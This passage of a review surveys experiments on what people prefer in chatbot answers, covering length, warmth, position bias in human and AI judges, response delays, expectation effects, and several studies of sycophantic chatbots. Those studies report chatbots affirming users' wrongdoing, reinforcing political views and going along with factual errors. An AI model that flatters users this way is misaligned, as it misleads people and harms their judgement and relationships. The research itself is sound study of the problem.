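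Warmth increased agreement with correct answers by almost as much, although this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), as did the result for all answers combined (p = 0.077). The experiment therefore gives some evidence that friendliness makes people more likely to agree with a chatbot, but little evidence that it makes them worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It can't show the effect of emojis alone, because they always came with compliments and emotional language. People also saw only a modest difference in warmth, rating the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66.

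Yazan and colleagues measured agreement, not which style people liked better. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) tested people's preferences for a related quality, how human an answer sounds. They trained a language model to sound less like a person, then gave it and the original model the same 500 prompts. Three people judged each pair of answers. The less human-sounding answer won 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

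The judges' comments suggest that they had opposite tastes despite this null result. Some liked the original for being "friendly" and "personable", while others found it "too friendly" or wordy. One objected that an AI can't feel anything and so shouldn't imply that it is sorry. But the less human-sounding answers also gave more information in fewer words, so a preference for their better content could have offset a real preference for warmth.

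Results from live conversations are mixed. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), people rated an emotionally sensitive chatbot as more capable and trustworthy than an insensitive one. In a small pilot for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people found an exercise-coaching chatbot without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying than an empathetic one. Someone who wants a weekly running plan may not want sympathy in every message, and participants did complain that the chatbots' replies were too long.

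### Padding, information and whose question it is

The finding that people prefer shorter answers seems to conflict with data on unaltered answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that, of all the features measured, length had the strongest association with people's ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings and almost nothing for words of caution. Hosking and colleagues also found that raters preferred longer answers, until repetition became a problem.

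The simplest way to reconcile these findings is that people like the extra information in most longer answers but dislike padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* instructed GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which left little to add except padding.

In practice, even those answers gained some content. In the sample pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the shorter answer is a plain sentence saying that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging and cycling as examples, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about the stress hormone cortisol. It also calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification". A reader who preferred the shorter answer might have been objecting to the extra words, the unwanted detail or the pompous phrasing. In another sample pair, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific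 one is in paragraphs, so a model that favours structure could have chosen the vague answer for its layout.

Other researchers have openly changed the amount of information as well as the length. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the more detailed answers contain more facts, statistics and citations, so a preference for them wouldn't be verbosity bias. An experiment would need to vary padding and facts separately to find out how much padding people will tolerate to get more information.

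Rewritten answers can also be unnatural. A compliment added to a finished answer may be clumsier than one in an answer that was warm from the start, and six answers in a row that begin "Amazing question!" could make a reader suspicious. However, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* instructed GPT-4o not to be over the top when writing the sycophantic answers. The even split on sycophancy therefore applies to mild flattery, and heavier praise might have done better or worse.

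The judges' situation matters too. On Prolific they earned a dollar for three or four minutes' work and had no personal need for the answers. This could make them careless, but having to justify each choice in writing could also make them more critical than Arena voters, who can vote without giving a reason. Jargon may fare especially badly here, because paid judges are reading technical answers to questions that other people asked. An engineer who had asked such a question might have wanted the technical terms.

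For flattery, the same difference could change the result entirely. The person judging the answer about modern art had not called modern art lazy and might well have loved it. If so, the sycophantic version agreed with an opinion the judge disliked. Such judges could split evenly and still strongly prefer answers that agree with their own opinions. Researchers can test for that preference only by letting people give the chatbot their opinions themselves.

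## Experiments on order, position and prior expectations

Two people can read the same answer and rate it differently because one read it second, waited longer for it, or believed a better model had written it. Rewriting experiments try to keep these conditions constant, but other experiments have varied them to see how much they affect ratings.

### Three ways to set up a comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to find out which of two chatbots writes better wedding speeches. She can show people a speech from each, side by side, as Arena does. People can read them in either order, but many will start with the one on the left or at the top, and some may pick it without finishing the other.

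In a sequential comparison, each person tries one chatbot and then the other. This suits long conversations, which are hard to follow side by side, but it can increase the effect of order on people's judgements. People may remember the first conversation and judge the second against it (a primacy effect), or they may prefer the second because they remember it better (a recency effect).

She can also recruit a separate group for each chatbot. Each participant then sees only one speech, so order can't affect the ratings. But some people rate everything generously, and one group may happen to contain more of them, so she needs many more participants. Participants also have no second speech for comparison, so they judge the one they see against whatever they expected.

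When each person sees both speeches, the usual remedy for order effects is counterbalancing, where half the people see A first and half see B first. In a large study, picking the order at random for each person works nearly as well. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two suggestions for their next lines of code, one above the other. Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one, so a programmer in a hurry has a reason to favour the top. The tool therefore randomises which model's code goes there.

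### Separating preference from position

Suppose answer A beats answer B in 60% of votes when A is shown first and in 48% when A is shown second. A's order-balanced win rate is the average, 54%, so each position shifts the result by 6 points. A researcher who always showed A first would overstate its lead, and one who always showed it second would conclude that people preferred B.

*Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) gives the same calculation as a formula for AI judges:

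balanced P(A beats B) = ½ × [P(A wins when A is first) + 1 − P(B wins when B is first)]

In the example, B wins 52% of votes when it comes first, so the formula gives ½ × (0.60 + 1 − 0.52), or 0.54.

An alternative is to add a "home advantage" to the Bradley-Terry model, as a sports statistician might for a team playing at its own ground:

P(A beats B when A is first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + h)))

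The advantage of going first, h, changes sign when A comes second. In the example, a − b ≈ 0.16 and h ≈ 0.24, so on the leaderboard scale A is about 28 points better than B, while going first is worth about 42. Position can therefore matter more than the difference between two closely matched answers, even when it shifts only a few votes in a hundred. *Lower Bounds on the Bayes Risk of the Bayesian BTL Model* (2017), a theoretical paper, supports the simpler remedy of running equal numbers of comparisons in each order, so that the advantage cancels out.

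Balancing the order in which answers appear keeps position from favouring either answer on average, but it doesn't remove the bias from individual votes. If one voter in five always picked whichever answer came first, and the other four preferred answer A to answer B 60% of the time, A's win rate under balanced order would be 58%. A would still rank above B, but by a smaller margin. A reward model trained on those votes would learn from data in which a fifth of the choices depended only on position.

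Random error, as well as position bias, can make a judge change her verdict when the order of two answers changes. In *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, Li (2025) considers a judge who makes a mistake with probability e in either order. She will contradict herself on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of the swapped pairs, so an error rate of 10% produces contradictions in 18% of them.

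When the AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) saw the same two answers in both orders, they picked the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in only 4.2%. Carelessness alone can't explain this difference, because a judge who is merely careless should pick the first position twice about as often as the second.

### How much position sways people

People seem to be less sensitive to position than many AI judges. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human comparisons for training reward models, annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1%. The researchers suggest this may be a recency effect, but stronger models may also have written more of the second answers. They cite position biases of 25% to 75% in early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as judges.

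*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, tested position more directly by repeating 10% of its pairs with the order reversed. The human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. By Li's formula, an ordinary error rate of about 5% could explain the verdicts that changed. The study's AI judge was also more than 90% consistent, so AI judges aren't always less consistent than humans.

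*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time when the positions were random. This may not show that people lack a position bias, because if the researchers shuffled the answers after people had voted, the split would be even whatever biases the voters had. The result for the three AI judges doesn't have this problem. All of them leaned towards the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* leaned towards the first, so a developer can't assume that AI judges share one bias and correct for it in advance.

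People may also trust the top answer because they assume the answers are ranked. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using an AI coding assistant, one participant assumed that the tool had ranked its suggestions and that the top one must be the closest match. This assumption is sensible for search results, but it would mislead someone voting on answers shown in random order.

There is less evidence on primacy and recency when people try whole chatbots one after another. A choice experiment with agreeable chatbots (see the next section) found no order effect, though screen position did have an effect in PRISM-X (discussed later, in connection with training). The small human biases found so far are a good reason to balance the order, but they are unlikely to explain preferences as strong as the one for structured answers in the rewriting experiment.

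### Openings and unread endings

Someone who judges an answer after its first paragraph may never notice a mistake in the last one. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) placed short statements of identity, such as "I am a woman.", in front of answers and measured how reward models' preferences changed. They tested models rather than people, so their finding of "prefix bias" doesn't show how much weight people give to an answer's opening.

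In one test, researchers trained a reward model on legal advice from the discussion site Reddit, then had it compare two copies of the same answer. It preferred the copy beginning "I am a woman." to the copy without a prefix 98.8% of the time. With "I am a man." as the prefix, the figure was 93%. When the researchers added "I am a woman." to only the worse of two different answers, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, from about 79%. A few irrelevant words can therefore sway a reward model, but the test did not include human judgements, and a statement of identity is an unusual way to begin legal advice.

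Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut off the later part of both answers in each comparison and trained reward models on what was left. When the answers were comments written and judged by people, a model trained on whole comments scored 70.1% on RewardBench, one trained on the first half of each comment scored 70.6%, and one trained on the first quarter scored 67.1%.

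A model can predict people's choices from the first half of each comment even if they weighed the whole comment, because a knowledgeable writer's first and second halves are both usually better than an ignorant writer's. Cutting both comments by the same percentage also leaves the longer one longer, so the model could still base its predictions partly on length.

In another of their collections, the overall score barely changed when the researchers cut the answers in half, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2% and accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. A more direct test would join the opening of one answer to the ending of another and see which part influenced people's votes more.

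Voting times give some idea of how much people read. Across Copilot Arena's 11,604 votes, users took a median of 7 seconds to choose between two pieces of code after seeing them. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that users considered both. That is plausible for a line or two of code, though half the votes took less time. Seven seconds is too short to read two full-page answers.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) is more cautious about the same tool. It keeps only the votes for the second suggestion, because a programmer who accepts the first may never have looked at the second. This rule removes many hasty votes, but it also removes every careful vote for the first suggestion, and it doesn't measure how many voters skipped the second.

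### How long the answer takes

Waiting for an answer can improve people's opinion of it. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people each completed three tasks with GPT-4o. Some wrote things such as slogans, and others gave advice, for example to a colleague struggling to concentrate at home. The replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

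On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on average after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). The wait had no clear effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trustworthiness, or on whether the answers met expectations. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

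These are small effects on two of seven ratings. The result for thoughtfulness is fairly convincing (p = 0.007), but with seven ratings tested, the one for usefulness (p = 0.028) could easily be due to chance. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. An extra half-second was enough to exclude someone from the 2-second group but not from the 20-second group, so people with slow connections may have been excluded more often from the 2-second group.

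*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found the opposite. Longer delays made people rate an animated character as less competent and less engaging, and made them less willing to talk to it again. Silence is more awkward in a live conversation than during a wait for written advice.

The design of the experiments may also matter. Participants in the study of virtual agents met characters with different delays and could notice that one was slower. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, each person experienced only one waiting time, so they had nothing faster to compare it with. A modest delay might therefore make an answer seem more thoughtful when people see it alone, but count against it when they can compare it with a faster one.

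Copilot Arena shows both suggestions only once the slower one is ready, so speed doesn't affect which one programmers choose. Speed still affects whether they vote, because they are less likely to accept either suggestion after a long wait. The developers therefore began pairing models to shorten the wait, which cut the median from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

### What people hear about a model before they use it

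Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of a first-impression effect in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave each of 162 people one of six models. The six were a weak, a middling and a strong model from OpenAI's GPT family, and the same from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, participants saw a page with the model's name, its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity.

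For a third of the participants, the page described the model they were about to use. For another third it described a stronger model from the same family, and for the rest it described a weaker one. So someone using GPT-3.5 might expect GPT-5, or vice versa.

Everyone then did the same three tasks in the same order. They used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job, and invent funny phrases from sets of initials, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. They rated the model before and after the session on two questionnaires, one about its usefulness and ease of use and the other about its intelligence.

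| Page shown | Usefulness and ease before use (1–5) | Intelligence before use (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Before typing anything, the oversold group rated the AI 0.25 points higher on usefulness and 0.67 points higher on intelligence than the undersold group did. Both gaps were statistically significant. Most of the intelligence gap came from underselling, since the oversold group's rating was only 0.13 points above that of people who had read an accurate description.

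After the three tasks, ratings had risen in the undersold group, fallen in the oversold group and fallen slightly in the matched group. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. They plot the average changes, but they don't report the average ratings after use or test whether the remaining gap could be due to chance. The initial gap is well established, but its size after about an hour of use is therefore uncertain.

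The narrowing is also hard to interpret because the groups didn't use equally good models. A family's weakest model can't be undersold and its strongest can't be oversold, so two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family and two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. Their ratings could have moved closer together because the undersold group had better models. For the same reason, any lead that the oversold group kept would understate the effect of the description. Only the people using the middle models can be compared directly, and there were just 18 in each group.

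The description also changed how people worked, most clearly on the initials task. Oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, and their final phrases stayed about twice as close to the model's wording. Undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and built more on the model's suggestions. The description had no detectable effect on GPT-5's quality scores for the finished work, whereas using a model one step stronger raised them by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006).

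### Expectations, confidence and performance

Morabito and colleagues then examined which measures were associated with changes in people's impressions of the model. In the table below, a value of 0.47 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the measure in the left column changed their impression by 0.47 standard deviations more in the model's favour.

| Measure | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
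|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The values for expectations and confidence are strong and clearly not due to chance, but neither value for quality is statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment therefore found no evidence that people who produced excellent work with the model had a higher opinion of it.

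The quality of a funny phrase or a job letter is hard to measure. When human raters scored a sample of the work, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with theirs on the letters and 0.16 on the phrases, and the raters agreed only modestly with one another. Such noisy scores make a real link between quality and impressions harder to detect, although they were reliable enough to distinguish weak models from strong ones.

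The other measures are also closely related to the impressions they are supposed to explain. People who say that a model exceeded their expectations are already expressing a favourable opinion of it. The researchers treat confidence as an independent measure because it concerns the user's ability, not the model's. But they asked people how well they could do each task "using the chatbot", so a good opinion of the chatbot could raise those answers too. The results show that people's impressions varied with their experience of the session. They don't prove that meeting expectations caused the change, or that people ignored the quality they saw.

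### From named models to blind votes

Morabito and colleagues argue from these results that users' ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, reflect how users' expectations were managed at least as much as the models themselves. For leaderboards, this claim goes well beyond the experiment, because the participants knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using, while Arena's votes are blind. Like the cola tests, the experiment shows why blinding is worthwhile.

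Other research supports hiding the source. In *Label Effects* (2026), people trusted the same text more when a label attributed it to a person rather than an AI, and eye-tracking showed that they relied heavily on the label. Sun, Dillion and colleagues also report in *From Expectation to Evaluation* that cues about source and expertise bias human judgement.

The effect of expectations also depends on the type of judgement. Morabito and colleagues' participants rated a single model on a fixed scale, so high expectations could directly lower its score. An Arena voter compares answers from two unnamed models. If she expects a great deal of AI in general, she holds both answers to the same high standard, which needn't favour either one.

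Termignon and colleagues say that hiding the names reduces expectations, but it doesn't remove them entirely. A regular user may recognise a favourite chatbot from its usual phrases or layout. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of blinding depends on whether people can do this, but their experiment didn't test it.

General expectations can also affect how often voters reject both answers. Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. The share of "both are bad" votes rose over time. After accounting for changes in the questions, models and interface, the researchers attribute the rest of the rise to the judges themselves. Higher standards are a reasonable explanation, but so are changes in the questions that the researchers' measures missed. Either way, a vote against both answers doesn't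 rank one model above the other.

The warning applies much better to ratings given inside a product, such as the hearts in Meta's chatbot or satisfaction surveys. These users know which product they are judging and may have read about it beforehand. Leaderboards can also shape their expectations. The reasoning and creativity scores on Morabito and colleagues' introductory page came from the models' positions on Arena, so blind votes helped shape what people expected of a model they could name.

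## Experiments with agreeable chatbots in a single conversation

The judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, who split evenly on flattery, were not judging answers about their own opinions. In other experiments, people discussed their own conflicts, decisions and political views with chatbots, and researchers used hidden instructions to control how much the chatbots sided with the user.

### Affirming or disapproving

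In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

In two of the experiments, participants read a written scenario and imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is in the wrong. Reddit users had blamed the person whose role participants took, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their imagined actions or agreed with the Reddit users. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions about themselves and the reply.

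In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot affirmed their behaviour and the other disapproved. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later used the same method and published the instructions for the affirming version. The chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and could not suggest steps such as apologising unless the user asked about them.

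The table gives the estimated effect of getting the affirming version instead of the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales. All the effects are statistically significant.

| Measure | Scenarios, with tone varied | Scenarios, with source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
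| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief of having been in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People whose adviser took their side thought better of it, and much better of themselves. The effects were smaller in the live chats, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrel than about one described in a scenario, and have already made up their minds. The preference for the affirming chatbot in those chats was clear but far from universal. Judging from the reported margins of error, if one person were picked at random from each live-chat group, the one with the affirming chatbot would be more eager to return about 59% of the time.

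The scenario experiments also tested agreement separately from friendliness. In one, Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, informal style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on quality ratings or on willingness to return. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) made a similar separation, using chatbots that either adapted to the user's position or kept a balanced one, and either complimented the user or did not. Agreement raised trust when the chatbot gave no compliments.

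In the other scenario experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply. They rated it higher than did those who thought an AI had written it, but the affirming reply had much the same effect on both groups.

The lack of a neutral chatbot for comparison weakens all three experiments. Cheng and colleagues did not include one because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer being told they were right to being told they were wrong, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over even-handed advice. They also cannot show how much of the gap comes from people liking the affirming chatbot and how much from their disliking the disapproving one.

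### A choice between three styles

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because language models tend to side with the user even without instructions to do so, the researchers had the model write a reply and then used a second pass to remove any validating language.

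In their Study 2, 391 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on, discussed it with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, and rated the support they had received. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support (understanding and care), 0.73 higher on esteem support (validation and recognition of strengths), and 0.39 higher on giving people certainty about what to do next. The difference in informational support (practical advice and new perspectives) was only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

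These ratings don't match what people say they want from a chatbot. In Study 1, a separate group of 228 people said they would value emotional and esteem support much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but would value information about equally from either. The sycophantic chatbot was rated better at the kinds of support that people mainly want from those close to them, and no better at giving information.

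Study 5 is closer to a vote on Arena. Each of 500 people described a personal situation and then had a three-turn conversation about it with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The researchers labelled the chatbots only as Models A, B and C and randomised which label each one got. Participants then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

The sycophantic chatbot won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected from an even split. The reported test statistic implies that the other two won about 25% and 20%. If the people who chose the third-placed chatbot had instead split between the top two in the same proportions as everyone else, the sycophantic one would have beaten the runner-up with 69% of the votes. That would be a lead of about 136 points on a leaderboard, far more than the small advantage for markdown in *Judging the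 Judges*. People were no more likely to choose the chatbot they had tried first, so a simple primacy effect doesn't explain the result.

People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice. People gave these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may be partly rationalisations, but they fit the support ratings in Study 2.

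This is better evidence that people like agreement than a comparison with a disapproving chatbot would be. But the second pass over the neutral chatbot's replies may have removed ordinary sympathy along with unwarranted support, and participants could not choose an unmodified chatbot of the kind people use. Nearly half of them also chose one of the less agreeable styles.

### Political opinions and perceived bias

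Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found similar results for political conversations in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Across three experiments, the 3,285 participants preferred chatbots that validated their political views to chatbots that challenged them, and chose to interact more with the validating ones. They also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them as highly biased.

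*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Depending on the group, the model validated their views, questioned them or had no special instructions. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic version made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The version without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

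A later experiment with 1,183 people tested two aspects of sycophancy separately, one-sided facts and validation. Some chatbots supplied facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated the user or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for the enjoyment. People's enjoyment ratings would therefore be a poor guide to how much a conversation had changed their views.

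People notice a chatbot's agreement when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But they can still miss the bias, because a person who is sure that her view of gun control is correct has no reason to think a chatbot biased for sharing it. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants likewise called the affirming chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest".

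Explicit warnings have a limited effect on this. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the affirming chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, which lowered their willingness to return to the chatbot by 0.15 standard deviations. A longer banner, which added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being, lowered it by 0.11. By a rough calculation, these reductions offset between a third and a half of the boost that affirmation gave in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. Neither banner reduced people's sense of being understood and cared for, or clearly changed how right they thought they had been.

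### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no such preference for extra agreement. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on values or taste, such as how much of three dollars to give to a stranger or how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

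For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes first. One version of the chatbot had instructions meant to make it resemble ChatGPT. The other had extra instructions to help people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons. Both mostly took the user's side, with 62% of the ChatGPT-like version's arguments supporting the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

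To measure preference, the researchers asked participants after each conversation to rate how useful and how enjoyable it had been, from one to five, and to say whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of their chatbot choices took effect, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly. Participants knew that the chatbots might differ in style, but not how.

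The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. People also asked for the same chatbot again 1.5 percentage points less often (the average was 65%), although this difference is only borderline significant. These effects are tiny, but with about 10,000 conversations the estimates are precise enough to rule out a substantial preference for the extra agreement in these tasks. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising usefulness by 0.18 points and repeat choices by more than five percentage points.

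The more sycophantic chatbot also stated fewer objective facts and gave the right answer less often in tasks that had one, so its lower ratings don't necessarily mean that people disliked its agreement. Participants may have liked its support slightly more but found it rather less helpful.

Conlon and Schwardmann were mainly interested in the effect on decisions, so they compared people who had started out leaning in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the two groups' final choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was about 0.81, as each group moved roughly a tenth of a standard deviation towards the other. The advice therefore moved people away from their first leanings, even though most of its arguments supported those leanings. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without any advice.

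Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups further apart. A likely reason the gap narrowed instead is that the advice contained useful information as well as support. If one person tends to guess high on a tax bill and another to guess low, a chatbot that calculates the bill will bring their guesses closer together, even if it praises both people's instincts. The ordinary chatbot did improve accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. But the gap narrowed about as much in tasks without one, where the chatbot may have raised considerations that people had overlooked.

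### Why the results differ

Differences in how researchers measured preference probably don't explain the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues used ratings, while Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues used a choice. Conlon and Schwardmann used both and found the same direction of preference with each.

A weak manipulation doesn't explain the result either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading ones of September 2026. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but less strongly than the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment.

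A better explanation is that the experiments started from different levels of agreement. People may like an ordinary chatbot much more than a disapproving one, but like a fawning one no more than an ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested the whole range in one experiment. In it, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

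On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the ordinary one on any of these ratings. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it would probably have detected a gain as large as the gap between the accuracy-first and ordinary versions.

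| Experiment | Sycophantic chatbot compared with | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving | Personal conflicts | Sycophantic rated higher |
| Rathje and colleagues | Disagreeable | Political issues | Sycophantic preferred |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, Study 5 | Neutral and challenging | Personal situations | Sycophantic chosen by 54.6% |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Policy questions | No clear difference |
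| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | Decision tasks | Ordinary rated very slightly higher |

Yu and Rau (2026) found in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* that too much agreement can even lower people's ratings of a chatbot. About 1,000 people read conflict scenarios with replies at one of five levels, from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell as the replies became more flattering. The scenarios weren't about the participants' own lives, which may have made excessive flattery easier to notice.

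Reactions to agreement also depend on the subject. Yu and Rau found that perceived warmth usually peaked at mild support, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for the most flattering replies. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) tested a model that went along with factual errors. The people who used it relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards. People presumably welcome agreement less when it gets in the way of a correct answer than when they are venting about a sister and have less information to lose. In Conlon and Schwardmann's paid tasks, for example, a wrong answer could cost participants money.

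The experiments on personal conflicts compared sycophantic chatbots with disapproving or neutral ones, while those on policy and decisions compared them with ordinary ones. This makes it hard to tell whether the results differed because of the subject or because of the comparison chatbot. Naveed and Fain's results suggest the comparison chatbot, since their accuracy-first version scored worse on the same questions where extra sycophancy made no difference. To test the effect of subject properly, researchers would have to offer people an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one for the same personal conflict.

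### Preference and benefit

Because these experiments assigned chatbots or their order at random, they are good evidence that a chatbot's stance changes how people rate it right after a conversation. These ratings don't measure whether the conversation helped people, and the two often differ.

Naveed and Fain also had 198 people revise two emails with feedback from one of the four versions. An AI grader that didn't know which version each person had used scored the revised emails 0.24 to 0.34 points higher than the originals on a five-point scale. Final quality did not differ significantly between versions, even though the accuracy-focused version had earned lower ratings in the policy discussions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the models on factual questions, the accuracy-focused version finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and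 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. People discussing a four-day week had little chance to notice this difference in accuracy, because the question has no agreed answer.

The effect on quarrels is harder to judge. Being less willing to apologise is a harm if the person was in the wrong, as Reddit users thought the people in the scenarios were. In the live chats nobody knew who was to blame, and some people may have had nothing to apologise for. The disapproving chatbot may also have made people feel guilty, which could explain part of the difference. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one.

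These experiments also do not show that the appeal of agreeable chatbots lasts. People predicted whether they would return while the conversation was fresh, and Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone did. In a separate trial, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks.

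## Whether the appeal lasts over weeks of use

Only repeated use can show whether the appeal of a pleasing style lasts. Two randomised trials have tested this by following people for weeks. In one trial, friendly chatbots lost most of their lead over plainer ones, but in the other, sycophantic chatbots kept theirs.

### Setting the dose of friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied relationship-seeking, behaviour in which a model presents itself as a friend. The friendlier versions of their chatbot joked, simulated emotion, described experiences they claimed to have had and expressed personal interest in the user. The least friendly versions were cold and formal.

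Most experiments control a chatbot's manner with hidden instructions, but someone who talks to it for a month has many chances to persuade it to drop them. In one study, simulated users asked the chatbot for a different style, for example by telling it to act more like a tool. Models controlled by instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while a model controlled with a steering vector shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

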